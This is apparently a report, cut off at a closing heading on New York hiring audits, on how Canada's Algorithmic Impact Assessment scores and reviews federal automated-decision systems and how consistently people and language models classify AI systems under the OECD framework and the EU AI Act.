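# What governments learned from piloting AI audit and risk classification schemes

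## Canada's risk-scoring questionnaire and its reviews

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs Canadian federal departments' use of software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of administrative policy across the federal government, issued the directive. The board's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain the directive and oversee departments' compliance. Jane Philpott, the board's president at the time, launched it on 4 March 2019, according to the Secretariat's news release *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019).

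Most of the directive depends on a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which a department completes about its own system before using it. The answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines whether the department must tell the people affected about the software, explain a refusal, bring in an outside expert or keep a human in charge of the final decision.

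Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Canada Trends and Developments*, count Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* among the first binding rules for government use of automated decisions. The directive was not a pilot, meaning a trial of limited length or scope that is meant to inform a later decision, since departments had to comply by April 2020 and none of its provisions were set to expire. Reviews were due unusually often, every six months (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021), and they supply most of the evidence on how the scheme has worked.

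The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing an application for a benefit, judging whether someone may enter Canada, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive applies whether a system uses hand-written rules or a neural network, and even if it only advises the official who decides.

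### From answers to an impact level

The Assistant Deputy Minister who runs the program, a senior departmental official, is responsible for the AIA, but in practice a team fills it in. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, recommends that the team include people who know the service, the data and the system's design. The team should also consult the department's privacy office, its lawyers and its specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for working out how a policy affects different groups of people.

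The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the department knows which duties to plan for, and again just before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system as built. The department then publishes the final version on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, each with a weight. The risk questions cover why the department wants to automate, who built the system, whether the system can explain its outputs, and whether it keeps learning in use. They also cover what kind of decision the system contributes to, how that decision affects rights, health, dignity and income, whether those effects are reversible, and how sensitive the data are. The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, how it checks data quality and protects personal information,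 whether the system keeps an audit trail, and how people can challenge a decision.

The questionnaire has grown since an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The two versions also distribute their points quite differently.

| Area | Earlier version: questions | Earlier version: maximum points | 2026 version: questions | 2026 version: maximum points |
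|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 51 | 126 | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 32 | 44 | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 34 | 46 | 41 | 77 |

Most of the new risk questions concern the technology itself. The system and algorithm areas together can now contribute 32 of 169 points, or 19% of the risk score, up from 6 of 126, or just under 5%, in the earlier version. Data still carries the most points, slightly more than impact. A system with the maximum impact score and no points elsewhere would score 52 of 169, or 31%, which is level II. Severe effects alone therefore do not put a system in the upper half of the scale, although real systems with such effects will usually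 also score points in other areas, such as for personal data or the type of decision.

The scoring rule stayed the same while the questions changed. The answers to the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. The answers to the mitigation questions add up to the mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches at least 80% of its maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. If it falls short of 80%, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, gives the impact level:

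| Impact level | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26% to 50% |
| III | High impact | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76% to 100% |

A system with a raw score of 52%, about 88 of the 169 points, belongs at level III on risk alone. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, the deduction reduces the score by 15%, to 44.2%, and the system drops to level II. With one mitigation point fewer, the department would have 79.2%, no deduction would apply, and the system would stay at level III.

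(The bands also leave a small gap between whole numbers. Raw scores of 85 and 86 points come to 50.3% and 50.9%, and the Secretariat's explanation of the scoring leaves open how the tool rounds them.)

### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board has since amended the directive but kept its four rising levels.

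| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus published documentation on the system | As level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
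| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on design and functions | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level. A department must publish its AIA before launch, test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor results, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on whether the system works.

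The requirements in the table increase most between levels II and III. Up to level II, a system can refuse someone a benefit with no human involved, and the department can run it without special permission. At level III, a person has to make the decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, has to approve the system. The 80% rule can move a system from level III back to level II.

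### The 80% line

A department that scores itself and falls a point or two short of 80% has a good reason to look for the missing points. It might earn them by doing more, such as holding another round of consultations with affected groups, since consultations carry 10 of the 77 points. That would be a real improvement, but the department could also gain the points by reading an ambiguous question generously, and the total would not show the difference.

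The rule gives departments very little reason to improve their mitigation scores unless doing so takes them across the 80% threshold. Raising a score from 20% to 79% earns no deduction, and raising it from 81% to 100% earns no further deduction. The deduction also changes the level only of systems whose raw scores are slightly above the bottom of a band. A raw score of 65%, for example, becomes 55%, which is still level III. Because the deduction is proportional, the range of raw scores that can drop a level widens as the risk rises. A system can fall from level II to I with a raw score of up to about 29%, from III to II with up to about 59%, and from IV to III with up to about 88%. No system can fall by more than one level.

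The all-or-nothing deduction has one advantage over a sliding one, which is that a department must put most of the safeguards in place before it earns anything. If a department with half the mitigation points got half the 15% deduction, the score would no longer drop suddenly at the threshold, but the system with a raw score of 52% would reach level II with only 26% of the mitigation points. It is defensible to set the threshold high enough to be meaningful and to keep the deduction small enough that it doesn't outweigh the risk score. The problem is that the duties tied to the score also change in a single jump.

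The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat strengthens the incentive by telling teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot describe, but on risk questions it means that a team that knows less about its system will record less risk. The effect should be greatest in the first assessment, when much of the design is still undecided. The second assessment is partly intended to correct it.

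Under the other instruction, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level; only a new AIA with updated information can. But many of those measures resemble the ones covered by the mitigation questions. A department could in principle carry out its level III duties, complete a new AIA, pass 80% on the mitigation questions and drop to level II, where some of those duties no longer apply.

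These calculations do not show that departments actually tune their answers. The Secretariat's reviews up to 2022 describe late publication and confusion over scope, but no case of tuning. A separate question is whether two teams would give the same answers about the same system.

### Peer review as the check on self-scoring

Peer review is the main safeguard against a flattering self-assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out the process. Reviewers first check the AIA's answers against the system's documentation and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them, because every later duty depends on the impact level. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choices behind the model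 and the department's readiness to comply with the rest of the directive.

A reviewer should have at least five years of relevant experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and work instead. Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, civil society organisations or contractors. The Secretariat strongly recommends using more than one reviewer at every level, because few people can judge both the statistics and the ethics of a system. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

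The department picks the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment, past involvement in the project and professional ties among possible conflicts of interest, and it warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A reviewer whose conflict can't be resolved should withdraw. Reviewers assess documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a review does not have to include a new test of the system. The department can then publish either the full report or a summary that it writes itself in consultation with the reviewer.

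Peer review is a reasonable check on a level II system that ought to be at level III, but it isn't required for systems that score level I. A system with a raw score of 28% and strong mitigation comes out at 23.8%, which is level I, so no outside expert has to check the answers behind that score. Publication is then the only external control, and it works only if somebody reads the AIA and knows enough about the system to object.

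### Five assessments in three years

In 2022, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat's policy team drafted a review of the directive for consultation, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They counted only five AIAs published since April 2019.

They offered three explanations. The directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought after 1 April 2020, the pandemic had pulled staff onto other work, and many institutions may not have known about the rule or understood which systems it covered. All three are plausible, but the same document cites a count by Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, of more than 300 AI projects in the 2019–20 fiscal year. The figures are not directly comparable, since many of those projects were experiments and many others would never affect an administrative decision. Even if only one in twenty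 had come within the directive, though, they would have required at least fifteen assessments.

Departments had also published some of the five assessments after their systems were running. The directive required publication but set no deadline, so this broke no rule, although the Secretariat had been encouraging departments to publish before launch. The federal compliance framework allows responses ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but by the time of the review the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it, even for ignoring the directive altogether.

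Bitar and colleagues proposed extending the directive to internal services. The original covered only services to people outside government, which left federal employees and many job applicants unprotected. By then, the press had reported that the government was using automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive posts. The draft cites New York City's law on hiring software as evidence of the direction other governments were taking. Bitar and colleagues also suggested replacing "recommend" with "support" where the directive described the systems it covered as those used to "recommend or make" a decision. Some departments took "recommend" to exclude software that played a smaller part, such as a tool that reads text from a client's documents.

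The directive required peer review but set no deadline for it and did not require departments to publish it. A department could commission a review after launch, too late to prevent problems, and keep the result private. The draft proposed that departments finish the review before the system went live and publish a plain-language summary.

The proposal on reasons for automation said that departments had often adopted AI because it was popular, without a clear need. The AIA asked about business drivers such as lower costs, but it did not ask departments to show that automation was necessary or that they would use the system only for the purpose that justified it. The proposal rejected a formal necessity test as too hard to define and apply consistently. It recommended adding questions to the AIA instead, in the expectation that outsiders could at least challenge the published answers.

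On timing, the fix was simple: publish the AIA before the system starts making or influencing decisions.

The draft's other changes included a duty to test models as well as data for bias, and a list, modelled on a 2016 French law, of what counts as a meaningful explanation. It also proposed reviewing the directive less often. The amendments from the first review had taken more than 18 months to pass, three times the interval between reviews, and the team was spending time on reviews that it could have spent helping departments follow the directive.

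Nearly all of this became binding. The federal Chief Information Officer announced the new text to departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and it took effect on 25 April 2023. Departments now had to publish the AIA and the findings of peer review before launching a system. The directive also now covered internal services. Instead of using the word "support", the final text covers systems used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client", which includes the intended tools. The interval between reviews changed to two years. Departments had a year to bring existing systems into line with the new duties, and six months for newer ones.

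Most of the people who shaped these amendments worked in government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat invited more than 20 groups to the second phase of consultation. According to its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, federal bodies made 58% of the written submissions and agents of Parliament, such as the Privacy Commissioner, made 18%. Academics and public-sector unions each made 12%. The Secretariat heard from others at roundtables, including the Canadian Human Rights Commission, but the written record contains very little from the people the systems assess.

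### The fourth review and the 2025 update

The fourth review dealt mainly with compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (2024), a set of consultation slides, lists increasing and verifying compliance as the first goal. It proposes that the responsible Assistant Deputy Minister approve each AIA and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual digest of the summaries. Before the review, the directive gave the Secretariat no routine way to learn that a department had not done an assessment.

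Under other proposals, departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides after a system's launch, and use those records to correct the system. Tests would cover accuracy and human rights as well as bias. The directive would also apply to the agents of Parliament, who had been exempt. The Secretariat suggested listing unacceptable uses in a companion directive, such as police action based only on a predicted crime score. It also proposed loosening the rules in one respect, by dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, arguing that no other federal rule still required it.

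The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also change the duties at each level. Public notice would begin at level I, training would be required at every level, and systems at levels I and II would need an Assistant Deputy Minister's approval, where they had needed none. Staff would also have to be able to override level I and II systems, although these systems could still make decisions without them. These changes would slightly narrow the gap in duties between levels II and III. A system that dropped from level III to level II would still lose its human decision-maker, but it would still have a named official who had approved it.

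According to the timetable in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat consulted until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish in late spring. It seems to have come close to meeting that schedule. *Policy Summer Reading List*, an undated post from the online advertising trade body IAB Canada, reports that the Secretariat updated the directive "this week". The post also refers to a new government, which fits the summer after the April 2025 election.

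The Secretariat's current guidance on the AIA shows that several proposals were adopted. It refers to a duty to approve assessments as well as update them, names the Open Government Portal as the place of publication, and cites two reporting clauses where the 2023 text had one. The questionnaire now covers topics the fourth review had proposed, such as who developed the system, how it performs for people with different identity characteristics and how it affects people with disabilities. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal study from November 2026, describes a duty to test data and models for accuracy as well as bias, which was in the 2024 draft but not the 2023 text. Some clause numbers differ from those in the draft, however, so the Treasury Board evidently made further changes before publication, and the draft is not a reliable guide to the exact duties at each level.

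### What the public record now contains

Departments have kept adding assessments. The Open Government Portal lists one from October 2021 for the vaccination-proof reader in ArriveCAN, the app that travellers used during the pandemic, and one from August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport program. Other entries cover a 2022 project to apply analytics to visitor records and a border agency app for remote reporting, whose record the agency modified in February 2026. Each entry offers the results as a PDF and as a machine-readable file. The Secretariat's guidance on the AIA doesn't give a total or a breakdown by level, so finding out how many Canadian systems are at level III requires opening the files and counting.

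In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems across federal departments, an early version that staff assembled from existing material, including published AIAs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found 409 systems at 42 institutions, 86% of them used internally for efficiency. The large share of internal tools explains part of the gap between the number of AI systems and the number of assessments, since a tool that summarises documents for staff may never affect anyone's legal rights. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because internal decisions about employees have been within scope since 2023.

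Das and colleagues found that the register's entries describe technical functions at length but leave out the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems depend on. The AIA asks about several of these, so when a system has both records, they are more useful together than either is alone.

### Reading the assessments from outside

Critics of the AIA have mostly complained that completed assessments explain little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the published assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It found a series of yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, including whether the stakes of the decision were "very high". The assessment contained almost nothing on why the system might go wrong, so a reader could learn that a department thought its system carried moderate risk but not what the risk was. The form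 asked only for the general type of training data.

The criticism was fair of the form at the time, and the Secretariat has since started to respond to it. The fourth review proposed open questions, including one asking departments to describe the model and another asking how they will avoid creating barriers for vulnerable people. The increase from 2 to 9 questions about the algorithm also partly addresses the criticism. More questions will not necessarily produce better explanations, and the score still does not reflect how well a department writes its answers.

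Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how officers handle them. It has published an AIA for the system and a peer review by the National Research Council, the federal research agency. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares both documents with Reddit discussions among visa applicants, and is the fullest comparison between an assessment and the views of the people it concerns.

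The department had done what the directive asks, but applicants still had to guess how decisions were made by comparing refusals and waiting times with each other. Das and colleagues describe three mismatches between the official documents and applicants' experience. Applicants could not access the logic that the documents present as transparent. Their prospects varied with nationality and travel history, although the documents describe one uniform procedure. Waiting also harmed applicants' families and jobs, which the impact assessment did not adequately capture.

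Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, because people with a refusal or a long delay have more reason to post. The discussions also cover Canadian immigration generally, so a complaint about delay may be unrelated to the triage software. The study is weak evidence that the tool treats anyone badly, but better evidence about who reads the AIA and the peer review. Officials and specialists can understand these documents, but the applicants in these discussions relied on each other instead.

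The same study describes a dispute over the directive's scope that the questionnaire cannot settle. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses application files so that officers can work through them faster. Immigration lawyers and advocates objected that officers were relying on the summaries and issuing refusals from standard templates, with reasons that bore little relation to the evidence. The department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not an AI system, and makes no decisions itself. The directive may still cover Chinook, because its definition includes any technology that assists human judgment. But the department first decides whether its own software falls under the directive, and software it leaves out is not scored, assigned a level or reviewed.

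### No equivalent for companies

The directive has influenced its own later versions much more than it has influenced the law for organizations it doesn't cover. The main attempt to impose similar duties on companies was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Part 3 of Bill C-27, which would have required businesses to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. Arnold and colleagues attribute its failure to the dissolution before that year's election, which ended any chance of reviving it in the same Parliament.

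Some people had hoped to carry the directive's design into legislation. A witness who had worked on the directive told the House of Commons industry committee that legislation could refer to something like Appendix C, the table that matches duties to impact levels. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the same witness said that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet, and nobody had developed one. This is a serious gap. The AIA can establish that a system is at level III and that the department must test it for bias, but the 2023 text sets no figure for how much bias is too much. A department can therefore complete every step without knowing whether its system is good enough, and a peer reviewer has no agreed standard to judge it against.

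Later federal measures are narrower. The public service's AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 covers the government's own use of AI. In June 2026 the government tabled Bill C-36, a privacy bill that would apply to the private sector. Blakes (2026), a Canadian law firm, advises companies to prepare by adopting procedures for transparency about automated decision-making and for people's wider rights to obtain, move and delete their data. A transparency duty of this kind resembles the notice and explanation requirements in the directive's table. Peer review, human decision-makers and approval by a senior official remain obligations of federal departments.

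## Whether people classify the same system alike

A risk classification scheme determines which duties apply to a system, so two competent assessors should put the same system in the same category. If they don't, the duties depend on who did the assessment, and one company may pay for testing, documentation and human oversight while a rival with an equivalent product does none of it. Enforcement is also harder, because a regulator can't easily call a low rating evasive when honest assessors disagree about it.

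Canada classifies systems by a points score. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly uses a list of high-risk uses, and an assessor checks whether the system's purpose is on it.

When a scheme adds up points from dozens of answers, one odd answer usually doesn't change a system's risk level. It can if the total is near a boundary, and a system with one severe effect can still get a low total if its other answers are harmless. A list of high-risk uses is easier to apply and explain, but the result can depend on how the assessor reads one phrase, and a harmful use missing from the list avoids the high-risk duties until someone adds it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, still has to judge risk when it updates the list, and companies have to when they classify their own products.

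### The first user tests

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, with a list of questions for checking a system against seven requirements, such as transparency and accountability. The Commission then piloted the list, partly through an online survey that closed on 1 December. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time Wiggin (2019), a British law firm, reported on the survey. The experts also interviewed selected organisations and took comments through an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The experts revised the list, turned it into a self-assessment tool and presented it on 17 July 2020.

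Surveys and interviews of this kind can show whether organisations find a checklist workable, but not whether two organisations would answer it alike for the same system. The checklist also doesn't assign a risk level, and using it is voluntary.

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes a more direct test, in which 361 people in the United States made 1,831 classifications in two rounds in late 2020. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read short descriptions of systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that plays the board game Go, and rated each one using one of four frameworks. Three frameworks covered only autonomy and impact. The fourth had nine questions and was an early version of a framework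 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people gave the same answer. The OECD version produced consistent ratings 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the best of the simpler frameworks. People agreed more about impact than about autonomy. With the best simple framework, they rated impact consistently for five of eight systems but autonomy for only two. That framework named its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception", which worked better than grades such as high, medium and low. A summary sheet also improved the results.

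People sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In the OECD version, 76% of respondents rated a program that predicts drug interactions as having medium autonomy, while the experts who supplied the reference answers had chosen low.

The OECD framework was also hard to use. *Lessons Learned* (OECD, 2021), a set of early notes on testing it, covers 114 classifications by 38 people. Of the people who read a framework's instructions and then classified nothing, 76% had read the OECD's. The notes also describe a recruitment tool at a retail company that could belong to either the retail sector or administrative services, and the draft framework gave no rule for choosing.

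In June 2021 the OECD put a fuller version out for public consultation, and people again used it to classify real systems. The OECD (2022) published the results in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. It received more than 850 survey responses, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of the seven systems it had supplied. Another 18 people classified a system of their own choice. The table shows selected results for the seven systems. "High agreement" means that more than 75% of people gave the same answer when there were two options, or more than 65% when there were three.

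| Criterion | Possible answers | Average agreement | Systems with high agreement, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether data identify a person | 2 | 85% | 6 |
| Whether users can opt out | 2 | 78% | 4 |
| Impact on critical activities | 2 | 70% | 2 |
| Risks to human rights | 3 | 70% | 4 |
| Effects on well-being | 3 | 68% | 4 |
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% | 1 |
| Quality of the data | 3 | 52% | 1 |

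These percentages overstate how much people agreed. If 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and 30% answer no, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The number of people who classified each system also ranged from 7 for one that detects icebergs to 51 for a shopping recommendation engine. Since most people never finished, those who found the questions hardest had probably dropped out.

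The OECD concluded that respondents were more consistent about a system's context and effects than about its technology. This difference appeared on questions with three possible answers, where agreement averaged about 67% on context and effects and 58% on technical matters. On questions with two possible answers, the averages were almost the same, at around 75%.

Experts can disagree too. The experts who supplied Aiken's reference answers judged that the credit-scoring system did not perform a critical activity. But in its worked example of a credit scorer, the OECD answered yes to a closely related question, whether a disruption would affect essential services.

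After the test, the OECD reworded several questions and marked criteria with inconsistent answers as ones to apply only "where objective and consistent information is available". It kept autonomy among the unmarked core criteria, presumably because policymakers care about it, even though respondents agreed less on autonomy than on some of the marked criteria. The framework is voluntary and imposes no duties, but two UK health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the assessment institute NICE, were adapting it to sort technologies for evaluation.

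### Sorting 106 systems under the draft EU law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In a private study, *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, checked the draft against 106 systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, logistics and human resources. Its analysts assessed whether each system met the draft's definition of an AI system, whether the law would apply to it or ban it, and whether it was high-risk.

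Reviewers classified 19 of 106 AI systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. They could not decide on the other 42 (40%), so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Some fields were harder to classify than others. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

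Many of the doubts came from single phrases. For example, the draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The analysts couldn't tell whether this included software at the telecoms company Swisscom that sends each caller to the employee best suited to help. They also couldn't rule out a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi, because it considers a customer's preferences and then gives instructions, such as how to peel a pineapple.

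The Swisscom case is hard to classify, but the chatbot is not, because the phrase came from a section on employment and someone cooking at home is not the chatbot maker's employee. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates how unclear the draft was. appliedAI reports that, in its discussions with the EU institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to end up as low-risk. It also expected companies in doubt to choose high-risk, so lawmakers and companies were likely to classify the same systems differently.

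The figure measures the analysts' own doubt, not disagreement between independent assessors. appliedAI urged the EU institutions to classify the unclear cases themselves and see whether their own people agreed. Its sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute, kept collecting cases, and its *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 systems, including the original 106.

### The high-risk test as adopted

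*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the final Act's two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Both routes classify a system by what it is for, regardless of the technology inside it.

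Article 6(3) then provides an exemption that the Commission's original draft lacked. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
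- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities on request, but it doesn't need approval. Employers in New York City also decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

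The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). A draft appeared on 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out its interpretation of the main concepts and give practical examples. Under the draft, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), general-purpose systems such as chatbots count as high-risk unless the provider limits their intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and the terms of service.

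The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines anyway, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The duties for listed uses have been postponed to December 2027.

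### A tool that only reorders applications

Suppose a company sells software that reorders the applications for a job. The software rejects nobody and shows no scores, and a recruiter makes every decision.

Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular" to analyse and filter applications and to evaluate candidates. The company would have a weak argument if it claimed that sorting is not filtering, because the words "in particular" introduce examples and the software is only for recruitment.

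The company has a better case under the exemption, where it can argue that ranking applications is preparatory work, like the indexing and searching of files that the Act's preamble mentions. The strength of that argument depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking. A recruiter who reads all 400 applications may be influenced only slightly by their order. But if the recruiter starts at the top and stops after finding ten good candidates, the order determines which applications get read, and the software has in effect rejected an applicant in 300th place. The company has to classify its product before selling it, when it may not know how its customers' recruiters will use it.

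Checking whether a system profiles people settles many of these cases. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job fits this definition, so it is high-risk whatever the recruiter does. Software that sorts applications by arrival time does not evaluate anyone, and may not be AI.

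Reasonable readers disagree about the cases in between. For example, a language model might read each CV and move up applicants who have a forklift licence, which the job requires. One reader sees a tool that finds a fact the recruiter would have checked anyway, while another sees an automated evaluation of someone's qualifications and worries that the model will misread a licensed driver's CV. Both readings are defensible when the model checks a single yes-or-no fact. The second is stronger when the model weighs several facts against each other, because it is then comparing candidates. Under the first reading, the company needs a written explanation; under the second, it has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements.

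An employer could also paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's provider has excluded recruitment from its permitted uses, the employer has changed the system's purpose, so Article 25 of the Act makes it responsible for the provider's duties. Many employers would not realise that they had classified the system by using it this way.

### Language models as classifiers

A much larger test from 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used language models to classify the products of 628 German startups under the adopted Act. A model with web search collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' public material. Five models from different developers then classified each use, which received the most common label, or the lower-risk label if there was a tie. Two human reviewers checked the results, and each startup received the label of its riskiest product.

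The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, or 11%, usually because the public description left out a relevant detail. Of the other 559, they rated 25.4% high-risk, 26.3% subject only to transparency duties and 48.3% low-risk. The share of unclear cases was 40% in 2023, but both the sample and the method were different then, so the fall is not evidence that the law became clearer.

The models' labels matched the final ones for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. In 57 of the other 58 cases, the models rated the startup's risk too high. They put 197 startups (35%) in the high-risk category, and the reviewers kept 142 of them there. Overrating risk is safer for the public but expensive for the companies. The institute cites a 2021 estimate that first-year compliance for one product costs a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000.

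The 89.6% probably makes the models look better than they are, because the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the form. The study does not report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, which would have been more useful here. It also left out the Article 6(3) exemption, which is what makes the CV tool difficult to classify, because official guidance on the exemption did not yet exist.

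The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably read the law better, but they still could not supply facts that a website omits. The institute's example is shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well a language model could sort generated scenarios into the Act's risk categories. The model identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act defines less clearly. Scenarios written to fit a category are probably easier to classify than real products, so these figures are likely near the upper end of what that model could do in practice.

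*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) properly measures agreement between people, though on legal requirements rather than AI systems. Four raters independently sorted 87 requirements from the Act's high-risk rules. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was highest, at 0.73, for duties to produce documents, while one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on another category. The raters agreed least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI, a question that takes more expert judgment. All four had similar professional backgrounds, and according to the study, their agreement shows that they were consistent, not that they read the law correctly.

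### What guidance and courts can settle

Lawyers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that every legal category has unclear edges, and that guidance and court rulings gradually settle the cases that matter. Sometimes one sentence is enough to settle a case. appliedAI's analysts could not classify a tool that finds security weaknesses in computer networks, because some of its customers might run critical infrastructure. The EU governments' draft said that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would have made the tool low-risk, and the adopted Act's preamble says the same.

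Courts are less likely to clarify the exemption, because they need disputes and a company that exempts its own product may never cause one. A job applicant ranked 300th does not know that software chose the order, or that its maker wrote a memo explaining why the software was not high-risk. A regulator has to ask for that memo before anyone can challenge it. Even if a court defined "materially influencing", its ruling might not establish how far down the list recruiters read.

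The Commission could measure whether the guidelines make assessors agree by giving qualified people the same product descriptions, letting half of them use the guidelines, and comparing the answers. Aiken's respondents, who took 11 minutes on average, did better with a summary sheet, which gives some reason to expect the guidelines to help. The Commission asked stakeholders for comments on the draft, as it had for the assessment list in 2019.

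## How New York's hiring bias audits are calculated

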